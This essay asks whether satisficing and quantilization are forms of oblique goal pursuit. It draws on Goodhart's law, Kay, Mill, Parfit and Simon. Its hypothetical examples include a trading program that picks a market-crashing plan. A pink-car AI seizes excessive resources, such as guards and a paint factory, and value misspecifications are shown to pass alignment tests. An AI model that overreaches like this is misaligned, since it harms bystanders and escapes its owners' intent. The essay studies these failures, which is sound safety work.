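# Whether satisficing and quantilization are forms of oblique goal pursuit

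## The question, and the parts of a decision that a remedy can change

Obliquity is the idea that some goals are easier to reach by aiming at something else. The economist John Kay's *Obliquity* (2004) argues that the most profitable companies are not the ones most intent on profit. Satisficing and quantilization are decision rules. A satisficer accepts an option that reaches a set threshold instead of searching for the best one. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options, using probabilities from a trusted source, such as a competent human. Both belong to mild optimization, a family of designs for AI systems. LessWrong's forum entry *Mild optimization* (2020) describes the hope that such an agent will still pursue its goal, but in a "milder" way than maximising.

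An agent that maximises a stated goal may defeat what somebody wanted when they stated it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Obliquity and mild optimization may both help with this problem. Whether they are the same remedy depends on what each changes in a decision, so it helps to look first at the decision without either remedy.

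### Maximising a stand-in

Decision theorists usually model an ideal agent as one that maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Here a is an action, w is a way the world might be, P(w) is the probability of w, and U(a, w) is the utility of doing a if the world is that way. If utility is money, a plan with an 80% chance of making $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected utility of $70,000. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, even if the next best is only a dollar lower.

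The formula doesn't specify what U measures. If U measured exactly what people care about, there would be little to worry about. But people can rarely write that down, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. Neth's examples are test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. Proxies are useful because they move with the goal most of the time, but they become less reliable when someone selects hard for them. Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave this point, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

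A proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone cheating. Suppose a university department counts publications as a proxy for research success. At first, more papers mean more research. But time is limited, and eventually the easiest way to raise the count is to spend less effort on each paper, until the department is publishing many variations on one result. A search for high scores finds options that score well for any reason, including options where a high score no longer reflects success at the goal.

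How bad this gets depends on the starting point, as an example from Neth shows. Let the value of the world be x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and let limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best attainable world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, so an agent maximises x alone. It pushes happiness up to about 4.25 and beauty down to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), worth 4. Neth calls the condition that separates these cases Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

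So proxy maximisation is not always a disaster. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimization, the default is plausibly a regime in which pursuing the proxy works against the developer's intent, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Neth's (2, 2) case is a reason for some caution about the first claim. The second seems stronger, and a variation on the same example supports it. Maximising x from (3, 3) lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, while maximising x from (3, 1) raises it from 4 to 4.25. The proxy is 3 at both starting points, so nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing y, which the proxy leaves out.

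### A trading program

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of an expected utility maximiser that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Suppose a firm wants a program that makes money without seriously harming anyone. The firm's human traders might propose any of 1,000 plans, all equally likely. Of these, 999 do no hidden harm, and their projected profits are $1,000, $2,000, and so on up to $999,000. The remaining plan has a projected profit of $50 million, but it also causes $1 billion of damage, perhaps by setting off a crash. The program ranks plans by projected profit. The projections are accurate, but they don't include the damage.

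A maximiser compares 1,000 numbers and picks the largest, $50 million, so it is certain to choose the harmful plan. If the damage counts dollar for dollar against the profit, this choice loses $950 million, even though a harmless plan worth $999,000 was available.

A maximiser that considers the harmful plan will take it however rare it is, even if it is one plan among a million or one that a human trader would propose once in a century. A wider search, if anything, makes matters worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one such plan.

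A program that just copies the traders picks one of the 1,000 plans at random. Its average projected profit is $549,500. It picks the harmful plan one time in a thousand, so its expected damage is $1 million per decision and it loses $450,500 on average. It is not a good trading program either, but its expected damage is a thousandth of the maximiser's.

The score in this example is a very good proxy by ordinary standards. It is exactly right about 99.9% of the plans. An auditor who checked 100 plans at random would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result that fits the case. They consider a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect by human lights and not all equally good, and an agent whose values have passed a test: they may differ from human values in at most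 a fraction β of the states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if optimizing for them ever harder is sure to drive human value down to its lowest possible level. Catastrophic values can pass the test if and only if β is at least one divided by the number of states. In other words, one wrong state is enough. With 1,000 plans the line falls at 0.1%, which is where the trading program sits. (The theorem says that such values *can* slip through the test. It does not say how often training would produce them.)

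### Four parts

Someone who wanted to repair the trading program could work on any of four parts of its decision.

The goal is what somebody ultimately wants. In this case the firm wants profit without serious damage, and the program may have no representation of that goal. In Kay's examples, by contrast, the goal belongs to the company or person making the decision. Both obliquity and mild optimization leave the goal unchanged.

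The target is the quantity, aim or rule that the agent uses to rank or admit options. Here it is projected profit. The obvious repair is to subtract the damage from the score, but nobody knows how to do that reliably, so other remedies are needed. One is to have the program rank plans by something other than profit, such as how well they serve the firm's clients, and expect profit to follow.

A remedy can also change the pool, the set of options that the agent considers. If the harmful plan is removed from the pool, the same maximiser, with the same defective score, picks the harmless plan worth $999,000. But somebody has to know which plan to remove. Each plan in the pool also has the traders' odds attached. A quantilizer uses these odds, while a maximiser ignores them and picks the highest-scoring plan in the pool.

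The last part is the selection rule, which the agent uses to choose a plan from its ranking. Examples include "take the best", "take any plan with a projection of at least $500,000", and "pick at random from the top tenth". All three can use the same ranking of 1,000 plans.

The formal literature keeps much the same pieces apart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, has a function U that people really want, a corrupted version V that the agent works with, a trusted probability distribution P over actions, and a fraction f that sets how selective the agent is. Cross and colleagues have human values f, agent values g, a starting distribution p over states of the world, and a number k for optimizing power. (The letter f, unhelpfully, means different things in the two papers.) One of their examples of an optimizer makes the probability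 of ending up in state x proportional to

p(x) × e^(k·g(x))

At k = 0, the agent doesn't change the starting probabilities. As k grows, it shifts more probability to the states with the highest g.

Their railway example shows what each piece does. An agent controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving, which gives four possible settings. Human values for the four are 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train makes a needless turn), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's values match on the first three, but it gives the crash 1.0. With equal starting odds, the formula gives a 25% chance of a crash and an expected human value of 0.50 at k = 0. These become 31% and 0.49 at k = 1, and 70% and 0.26 at k = 10. As k grows without limit, the crash becomes certain. The agent's values stay the same throughout, so these differences come only from how hard it selects.

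If we leave k at 10 and correct the one wrong entry, so that the agent values the crash at 0, the chance of a crash drops to about one in 9,000 and expected human value rises to 0.87. With the faulty values, turning k down achieves at most 0.50, at the gentlest setting. But correcting the entry requires knowing that it is wrong, whereas anyone can turn k down without knowing where the error is.

### Is it a real difference?

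On the face of it, obliquity changes the target, so that the company ranks projects by something other than profit, while mild optimization keeps the target and changes the selection rule. If that description were complete, satisficing and quantilization would not be forms of oblique pursuit.

The answer depends partly on what "indirectly" means in Kay's statement that goals are often best achieved when pursued indirectly. In a narrow sense, an agent pursues a goal obliquely when it guides its decisions by a different target, such as another aim, a proxy or a rule. In a broad sense, obliquity covers any procedure other than trying to maximise the goal, provided someone adopts it because it serves the goal better. A firm that installs a satisficer because maximising keeps ending in market crashes is oblique in the broad sense, but satisficing alone does not seem to make it oblique in the narrow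 sense.

That last qualification matters because we have to specify whose goal is at stake. The trading program ranks plans by projected profit, which was never quite what the firm wanted. Relative to the firm's goal, then, even the plain maximiser guides its decisions by a different target. Doing so may not serve the firm's goal, since the maximiser loses $950 million, and the example suggests that a substitute target can cause the problem as well as solve it.

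The line between target and selection rule may also be partly a matter of description. Suppose the firm forbids any plan that projects more than $1 million, which happens to block the harmful plan. One engineer might say that the firm has shrunk the pool, and another that it has changed the target, since the program now gives every plan above the cap a failing score. The program would behave identically on either description. Neth's list of responses to proxy failure has a similar ambiguity. It puts "Change the proxy" and "Chill optimization" under separate headings, which seems to match the distinction between target and selection rule. Yet he introduces the second as a variant of the first, and the procedure he describes is to stop optimizing when things get worse, build a better proxy if possible, and start again.

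Still, the railway numbers are evidence against treating the difference as only a matter of description. Correcting the target and weakening the selection required different knowledge and produced different amounts of safety and value. If they were the same change described in two ways, they would have required the same knowledge and had the same results.

### Two similar names

Two similar terms, "indirect normativity" and the "obliqueness thesis", have little to do with oblique goal pursuit. Nick Bostrom discusses indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying a procedure for finding an AI system's values, such as asking what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of listing the values directly. Obliquity concerns how to pursue a goal, not how to specify it. The obliqueness thesis could be confused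 with quantilization because Jessica Taylor has written about both. *The Obliqueness Thesis* argues that an agent's values are neither basically independent of its intelligence nor bound to converge on a single point as its intelligence grows, because agents do not divide neatly into a part that believes and a part that values.

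## How oblique pursuit works

Kay's favourite example of obliquity is the Panama Canal, the shortest way across the American continent from the Atlantic to the Pacific. A ship that enters on the Atlantic side comes out about 30 miles further east. Kay concludes that the best route to a place may lead away from it, and he applies the idea to companies, happiness, forests and cities.

The canal is a slightly awkward example because only its route was indirect. Its builders had good maps, wanted a short crossing and chose the route to get one. A reviewer in *Times Higher Education* complains that Kay's 2010 book stretches obliquity to include cunning, indirect military tactics and lateral thinking. The relevant cases here are those where somebody does better at a goal by not trying directly to maximise it.

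Kay's forest example is closer. From the late 19th century the US National Park Service put out every fire, however small, and the number of fires rose. Small fires burn up undergrowth and leave gaps that stop later fires from spreading, so the policy let fuel build up. In 1972 the service decided to let natural fires burn. Sixteen years later several fires joined together in Yellowstone and destroyed more than a third of the park's vegetation. The service now lets rangers judge each fire for themselves. Kay concludes that direct pursuit is a poor way to preserve a forest. But the service was directly pursuing the absence of fires, which is a proxy for a healthy forest. So at least some of the failures Kay attributes to directness are also failures of proxies.

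Kay recommends obliquity only for some situations, and *Think oblique* lists the conditions that suit direct and oblique approaches. Direct action works when people have clear objectives, can understand the system and know the available options. Oblique approaches work better when people learn their objectives as they go, when results depend on unpredictable reactions, and when people can consider only a few possibilities. Kay's 2004 essay ends with an example of direct action, in which a railway company bored a straight tunnel through a mountain so that it no longer had to clear snow from the pass.

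### A test of success and a way of deciding

Kay takes the part about happiness from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes a breakdown in the autumn of 1826, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and found that he would not. After he recovered, he still believed happiness was the end of life and the test of every rule of conduct, but he now thought people reach it only "by not making it the direct end". In his view, happy people have their minds on something else, such as other people's happiness or an art, which they pursue "not as a means, but as itself an ideal end".

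Mill's own story supports this theory less than one might expect. Before his breakdown he was already trying to reform the world rather than to make himself happy, and he broke down anyway. Perhaps this was because he kept checking on his happiness. He recalls congratulating himself on the certainty of a happy life, since he had placed his happiness in a project that could never be finished. He also restricts the theory to people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, though he thinks this describes most people.

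The philosopher Henry Sidgwick named the idea the fundamental paradox of hedonism and stated it more carefully. He writes in *Methods of Ethics* that "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim." Someone who sits down to a game for the excitement doesn't yet care who wins, but he has to start wanting to win to get the full excitement. Sidgwick finds hardly any such effect in passive pleasures. A glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating still gets hungry and enjoys his dinner.

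Sidgwick calls the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than hopeless, meaning that a sensible pleasure-seeker puts the goal out of sight some of the time. He thinks this is easy enough, because people often get absorbed in the means and forget their ends. Even someone who cared only about his own pleasure could come to care about something else by working at it.

Oblique pursuit depends on the distinction between a criterion, which defines success, and a decision procedure, which is how the agent chooses. Sidgwick points out that the two can have different ends, since a utilitarian should prefer motives other than universal benevolence if people produce more general happiness by acting from them. For someone with insomnia, the criterion of a good night is sleep, but trying hard to fall asleep is a bad procedure, and reading a dull book is a better one. In the morning, she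 still judges the night by how well she slept. Without the distinction, switching from trying to sleep to reading would count as changing goals rather than pursuing the same goal obliquely.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether it counts against a theory if people do worse by trying to follow it. His main example is the self-interest theory, which gives each person the ultimate aim that their own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it sets will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Adams (1989) explains that this is "indirect" because the damage comes from trying to follow the theory, or from being disposed to, rather than from doing what it recommends.

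Parfit describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she collapses and becomes depressed, and she knows she would be happier if she worked less. But she would reliably work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse. So Kate is happier overall if she cares more about her books than about her own happiness, even though this sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her.

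Parfit doesn't think this refutes the self-interest theory. Under the theory, people should have whatever motives would make their lives go best, even if those motives are not purely self-interested. The criterion can therefore justify using a different decision procedure.

Parfit also sets aside some cases as not worth discussing, such as a man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and who may misjudge the risk and end up in prison. Parfit blames the man's incompetence rather than the theory. That is fair when judging whether the theory is true, but incompetence is still an excellent reason to use a different procedure for making decisions, and many of Kay's examples depend on such incompetence.

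### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Some goals become harder to achieve when people pay attention to them. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, tested this for happiness with a laboratory experiment and a field study. In the laboratory, people who tried to feel as happy as possible while listening to Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, a piece that is neither obviously pleasant nor unpleasant, ended up in a worse mood than those who simply listened. The field study asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later asked how the evening had gone. About 83% were disappointed, and people who had expected more and prepared more tended to be more disappointed.

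The laboratory result is stronger evidence than the New Year's Eve result because the researchers chose who would try to be happy. But it covers only a few minutes of listening to difficult music, and being happy on command may be harder than being happy by choice. The New Year's Eve result may only reflect high expectations, since people who expect a wonderful party can be more disappointed than everyone else even if their evening was no worse.

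Schooler and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the effect. Someone who goes to a concert in order to become happy may enjoy the music less because he is treating it as a means. He is also likely to keep checking whether it is making him happy, which takes his attention away from the music. On either explanation, he has to replace the goal with another aim that he cares about for its own sake. A rule such as "go to concerts on Fridays" would not be enough if he spent every concert monitoring his mood.

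People can also be bad at calculating what serves their goal, or the calculation can take more effort than it is worth. When a Boeing director asked what return the company expected on the 747, the manager said there had been some studies but he couldn't remember the results. Kay doubts that better studies would have helped. A forecaster in the mid-1960s would have had to foresee the oil shock and decades of change in world aviation, and a model with so many open assumptions can produce whatever answer the client wants.

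Even a goal as familiar as one's own enjoyment is hard to estimate. In an experiment that Schooler and colleagues describe, people tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of expert judges when they just tasted the jams, but 0.16 when they first wrote down reasons for liking or disliking each one. In a follow-up with art posters, people who had analysed their reasons before choosing one to take home were less satisfied with it two weeks later. The jam result might only reflect a difference in taste from the experts, but the poster result doesn't depend on expert ratings. More deliberate assessment seems to have made people worse at predicting what they would like.

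When an agent can't reliably calculate how to reach its goal, it can follow a rule, a proxy or a trained skill instead. The thief who overrates his chances would do better with a rule against stealing. A company that can't forecast the profit from an aircraft can use a proxy, such as whether airlines want to buy it. Kay puts most weight on trained skill. In his view, the footballer David Beckham learned to bend a free kick into the corner of the net by practice rather than by solving the equations of motion.

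Other people's reactions can defeat a goal too. Kay compares a friend who buys you a drink with a man who buys you one in the hope of selling you mutual funds. Most of us can tell the difference and respond differently. He also gives the example of the retailer Marks and Spencer, which began serving its staff good, cheap meals after Simon Marks learned that a shop assistant who had fainted in front of him did not have enough to eat at home. Staff who believed that story would presumably feel differently about the company than staff who had been told the meals were meant to reduce turnover.

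In Parfit's starker version, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only passing driver a large reward for taking him home, to be paid on arrival. The man never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he won't pay once he is home. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there. The man would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

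In this case a disposition has to replace the goal, and the agent must actually have it. A policy of keeping promises only when doing so is in one's interest would not have persuaded the driver. Kay quotes Archbishop Whately's remark that a man who is honest only because honesty is the best policy is not an honest man. (Whether an agent would keep such a disposition once it could change itself is a separate problem.) The argument also depends on how well other people can read motives. Parfit admits that someone who could *seem* trustworthy, and break his promises whenever nobody would find out, might do better. So he assumes that everyone is transparent, and thinks his conclusions may also apply to real people because they are transparent to some degree.

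Finally, people may not know exactly what their goal involves until they have pursued it for a while. In *Why happiness and profit are best achieved indirectly*, Kay grants that pursuing a goal directly would work if we understood the goal and knew everything about how to achieve it, but he thinks we usually find out what our goals are in the process of accomplishing them. He uses the old story of three stonemasons, in which one says he is cutting a stone, another that he is building a cathedral, and the third that he is working for the glory of God. The masons cannot glorify God directly through their work, so for the time being they pursue an intermediate aim instead, such as building a cathedral, and revise it as they learn.

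Intermediate aims can mislead as well, and Kay says that oblique approaches often step backwards to move forwards. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested something like this in *Abandoning Objectives*. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search bred from the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and bred from networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished. In the harder maze, the first version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

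One search used closeness to the exit as a proxy for progress. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so this search kept breeding robots that drove into them. In novelty search, ending in a dead end soon stopped counting as new, so the search began to favor robots that went elsewhere. In both versions, the experimenters counted a run as a success only if a robot reached the exit.

This worked partly because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep producing new behavior by wandering away indefinitely, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Later methods restored the objective. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates by how they behave and keeps the highest scorer of each type. Dropping the objective altogether therefore looks like a poor general remedy, though a good one for deceptive problems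 with a limited range of possible behaviors.

### The narrow and the broad sense

In all of these examples except the use of practised skill, the agent guides its decisions by something other than the goal, such as a game to win, a rule against stealing, a promise, a cathedral or a new place in the maze. This is obliquity in the narrow sense. The broad sense doesn't require a different target. We can tell the two apart by asking what the agent looks at when it compares two options. A drug company that asks which compound would help patients more is oblique in the narrow sense. One that considers three compounds, estimates the profit from each and develops the first that looks profitable enough is oblique only in the broad sense, if at all.

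Mill's words fit the strictest form of the narrow sense, because he requires the person to pursue a different aim as an end. Sidgwick also writes of aiming at something else, but he says that the impulse towards pleasure defeats itself if it is *too* predominant, which leaves open that a weaker impulse would do no harm. Parfit's Kate and the trustworthy version of the stranded motorist both fit the narrow sense.

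Another of Parfit's cases fits only the broad sense. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he begs the robber to shoot the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little reason to stay. The man has served his goal by a procedure other than trying to maximise it. But it would be odd to say that he now has a different target, because he hardly has one while the drug lasts.

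Kay writes about obliquity in both senses. His examples of companies devoted to aeroplanes or medicine are oblique in the narrow sense, and so are his examples of happy people, since he quotes Mill to describe them. But on forests he writes, "We can and should be satisfied with an outcome that is good enough." That resembles satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced, and it doesn't mention a different aim. In DNA's interview *Profit can't be primary goal of business*, Kay contrasts maximising with "balance" and compares people to a boat steering along a winding river. In *Decision-making, John Kay's way*, he describes successful decision-making as "more limited in aspiration".

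He treats the two as one because aiming at something else and settling for something good enough are both sensible when the goal is complex and nobody can identify the best option. But they are still different responses to that problem, just as earning more and spending less are different responses to being short of money.

The broad sense also risks being too easy to satisfy, because nobody compares every possible option and so almost any real decision departs from full maximising. The requirement that somebody adopts the procedure because it serves the goal better rules out some of these decisions. It excludes a shopper who buys the third coat she tries because the shop is closing, but includes one who decides in advance to try only three coats because she knows that longer searches leave her tired and no better dressed.

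### Did Kay pick winners?

The companies are Kay's most famous evidence, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out, which is a serious problem. The *Times Higher Education* review calls him one-sided for using only supportive examples.

Jim Collins and Jerry Porras paired outstanding companies with merely adequate ones in the same industries. George Merck of the drug company Merck said that medicine is for the people and that profits follow, while John McKeen of Pfizer said that his company aimed to get profit out of everything it did. Merck was more successful. Kay reports the same pattern for Hewlett Packard and Texas Instruments, Procter & Gamble and Colgate, and Marriott and Howard Johnson. In each pair, the company that emphasized profit more in its declared objectives made less of it. If this emphasis made no difference, all four pairs would still come out this way one time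 in sixteen. Collins and Porras also started with companies that had already succeeded, so their pairs don't show how many companies with equally noble objectives went under.

Declared objectives are also weak evidence of how a company makes decisions, because they may be only publicity. Kay himself observes that firms often tell investors they have calculated how employee benefits affect earnings, but tell the press they look after employees because they care.

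The histories of single companies are somewhat better evidence, because the aim changes before the company's fortunes do. At Boeing, Bill Allen and his colleagues claimed to "eat, breathe, and sleep the world of aeronautics". After Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, the chief executive Phil Condit announced that the company would now measure success by return on investment and shareholder return. Boeing became warier of risky civil projects and fell behind Airbus in orders. According to *The Big Winners*, an extract from Kay's book, Condit's successors turned back to civil aviation, and by 2008 Boeing had regained its lead and its earlier share price.

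The share price is less helpful. In his 2004 essay, Kay reports that Boeing stock stood at $48 when Condit took over, rose to $70, and had fallen to $38 when he resigned in December 2003. The book extract gives $32, $59 and $34 for the same dates. Shareholders lost about a fifth of their money by the first set of figures and gained slightly by the second. The period also includes the slump in air travel after September 2001, so we would need to know how other aerospace companies did before blaming Condit's aims.

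Merck shows both the strength and the weakness of Kay's method. In 1995 its chairman announced that the company's main objective was to be a top-tier growth company. Merck then promoted its painkiller Vioxx to a mass market for which cheaper drugs worked as well. The drug aggravated heart conditions in a small minority of patients, and the company eventually withdrew it. Kay would predict this order of events. But Merck could no longer serve as his model, so he offers Johnson & Johnson, whose 1943 credo puts doctors, nurses and patients first and shareholders last. He chose it because it had become the drug company that had created the most value for its shareholders, which means he picked his example already knowing the outcome.

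An oblique decision can also be judged too early. The chemical company ICI moved into pharmaceuticals after the Second World War, and the division lost money until the discovery of beta-blockers in the 1960s. Anyone judging the decision in 1955 would have concluded that obliquity had failed.

Kay thinks profit-oriented companies are almost certainly more profitable *on average*, and he acknowledges that we don't hear about the innovators who set bold goals and failed. His claim for obliquity is about the most profitable companies. An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose 1,000 profit-oriented firms have returns that average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 1,000 oblique firms have returns that average 8% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If returns follow a bell curve, about 45 oblique firms will earn more than 25%, but only one or two profit-oriented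 firms will. Business schools will then study the oblique firms almost exclusively. Yet a founder who wants the best expected return should still choose to be profit-oriented. Oblique firms are also more likely to do very badly, as about 36 of them will lose more than 10%, compared with almost none of the profit-oriented firms.

In that example, obliquity serves the goal of being a spectacular success, not the goal of expected profit. So the company cases alone give a firm little reason to stop aiming at profit. The reasons have to come from the mechanisms, such as whether staff and customers can see the firm's motives and how badly the firm forecasts.

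### A trading program that serves clients

Suppose the firm with the trading program tries a narrow oblique strategy and has the program choose the plan, out of the 1,000, that best fills clients' orders. The firm's criterion is still profit without serious damage, and only the program's procedure has changed.

Some reasons for obliquity don't apply to this case. Mill thought people become less happy by thinking about happiness, but a program doesn't make less money merely because it calculates profit. The client-centred target can help for two other reasons. Clients may notice how the firm treats them and bring it more business. Projected profit also leaves out the damage that harmful plans do, whereas ranking plans by client service might happen to put them near the bottom.

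Whether it does depends on how the harmful plan makes its $50 million. Suppose the firm would trade on its own account, in volumes far beyond what clients have asked for, and profit from the panic. Clients' orders would then go through late and at terrible prices. The plan would score badly, so the program would ignore it without anyone having to identify it or know that it would cause a crash.

Suppose a pension fund has asked the firm to sell an enormous holding within the hour. The harmful plan sells everything at once, which fills the order faster than any other plan and earns the firm a large fee, but also sets off the crash and harms people who aren't clients. This plan comes top of the new ranking, so the program chooses it with certainty, as the profit maximiser did. The firm has changed how plans are ranked, but the program still always chooses the top one.

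For this strategy to pay off, the firm must be more than 99.9% sure that harming the market and serving clients well don't go together, though it doesn't need to know which plan is harmful. In the best case, the client ranking otherwise matches profit perfectly, so the program takes the harmless plan worth $999,000 unless the harmful plan comes top. The harmful plan loses $950 million, so the strategy breaks even when that plan's chance of coming top is about 1 in 950. If the client ranking is unrelated to profit, a harmless choice is worth $500,000 on average, and the break-even chance is about 1 in 1,900.

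The firm also has to measure how well the program fills orders, and that measure is another proxy. A natural choice is to compare the price a client gets with the average price that day. But a sale big enough to crash the market also lowers the average, so the client's price may still look good. The firm could add a penalty for moving the market, but it would then be trying to measure part of the damage directly, which it had hoped to avoid by ranking plans on client service.

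## How satisficing works

The firm could also keep ranking plans by projected profit and have the program choose a plan that is profitable enough. Herbert Simon described this kind of rule in 1955, although he was thinking about people rather than programs.

### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon imagines a man selling his house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. He scores any offer of at least that much as 1, for satisfactory, and any lower offer as 0, for unsatisfactory. If buyers approach him one at a time and he must accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next, he accepts the first one that scores 1 and stops looking.

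The two-valued scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equal, even though $25,000 is better. Simon defends this by pointing out that the seller may never have both offers in front of him. To get $25,000, he might have to refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. The two values may also be a fair approximation of a finer scale if extra money beyond a certain point matters little to him.

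*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and identifies two elements in Simon's rule, search and a threshold, which psychologists call an aspiration level. The threshold can change, as when a seller who gets only low offers for a month decides that $14,000 is enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) simulated a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of reward and values each option by how far its results exceed or miss the threshold. When no option could reach the threshold, the learner never settled on one. It lost less when it adjusted the threshold to the evidence.

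Simon also gives a version of satisficing for actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent first chooses a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes *all* belong to that set. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result, though there may be none, or several. A chess player can use this rule by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a game. Looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player, would normally involve about 10^24 legal variations. With his rule, he had to examine fewer than 100.

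This version doesn't use probabilities, which makes it easy to apply but can give strange results. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, describes a man at a racetrack who can keep his $10, bet it on a horse at 4 to 1, or bet it on a long shot at 24 to 1. He would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose the $10, since he would at least have had a chance of winning. He would not be satisfied to win only $50 or to go home without betting. Under Simon's rule, he should bet on the long shot even though it has a 96% chance of losing, because both possible outcomes would satisfy him.

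### What Simon wanted it for

Simon thought that economists credited people with more knowledge and calculating skill than anyone has. He wanted a theory of rational choice that real people could follow. There is some evidence that people choose this way. Salant and Spenkuch (2026) worked out where satisficing and maximising should lead to different choices when complicated options are harder to judge. They checked hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced chess players, and the moves matched the predictions of the satisficing model.

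Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. It can do better when nobody can list the possibilities in advance, or when there are too many for anyone to find the best one.

In Simon's examples, though, the house seller and the chess player judge options by the goal itself, so they are not oblique in the narrow sense. The seller wants money and looks at the price, and the chess player wants to win and looks for won positions.

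The trading program can find the largest projection almost instantly, so Simon's argument gives it no reason to satisfice. Its problem is that the projections leave out the damage. More computing power makes the best option easier to find, which weakens Simon's case for stopping early, but it also makes a defective score more dangerous.

If satisficing makes AI systems safer, it does so for a reason Simon didn't give. He designed it for agents with limited knowledge, and we can't assume it also works for agents with badly specified goals.

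### Three kinds of satisficer

People who write about AI safety use the word "satisficer" for at least three designs:

- A *stopping satisficer* looks at options one at a time and takes the first that passes a threshold, like the house seller.
- A *threshold satisficer* may take any option whose expected utility passes a threshold. The design doesn't specify which.
- A *capped maximiser* has a utility function that stops rising at some point, and it takes the option with the highest expected utility.

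A common example is a powerful AI system whose owner asks it to paint one car pink. The owner hopes it will paint the car and then stop.

Suppose the system is a capped maximiser whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. The system can never be certain that the first car is pink, since the paint might peel or its camera might be faulty. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so a plan with a probability of 0.9999 beats a plan with a probability of 0.999. It might therefore paint a second car in case somebody steals the first, then post guards around both, then buy the paint factory. Each step adds a little to the probability and nothing in the utility function counts against it, so the cap on utility doesn't limit how much the system will do to raise that probability.

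A threshold satisficer doesn't have this drive. If it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, then painting the car and stopping is good enough. But buying the paint factory is also good enough, because a plan that succeeds with a probability of 0.99999999 passes the threshold too, whatever else it does to the world.

(Simon's own rule for uncertain outcomes wouldn't help here. No plan *guarantees* a pink car, so no plan would pass.)

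The rule therefore doesn't fully determine what a threshold satisficer will do. Someone who knows a maximiser's utility function and options can work out what it will do, apart from ties, but the same knowledge about a threshold satisficer gives only a list of things it might do. It might paint the car, hire a painter, or paint the car and then repaint the rest of the street. It might even build a maximiser to do the job, which raises the separate question of whether a satisficer would stay one. Nothing in the rule limits a satisficer to the minimum needed to reach its threshold. We tend to imagine that it would stop there, probably because an easily satisfied person would. Designers who want low effort or few side effects have to define those things and add them to the rule.

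A stopping satisficer is better defined because it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, but nobody can predict which plan that will be without knowing its search order.

### A $900,000 threshold

Suppose the firm tells its trading program to accept any plan with a projected profit of at least $900,000. One hundred harmless plans qualify, with projected profits from $900,000 to $999,000. The harmful plan, at $50 million, also qualifies, so there are 101 acceptable plans.

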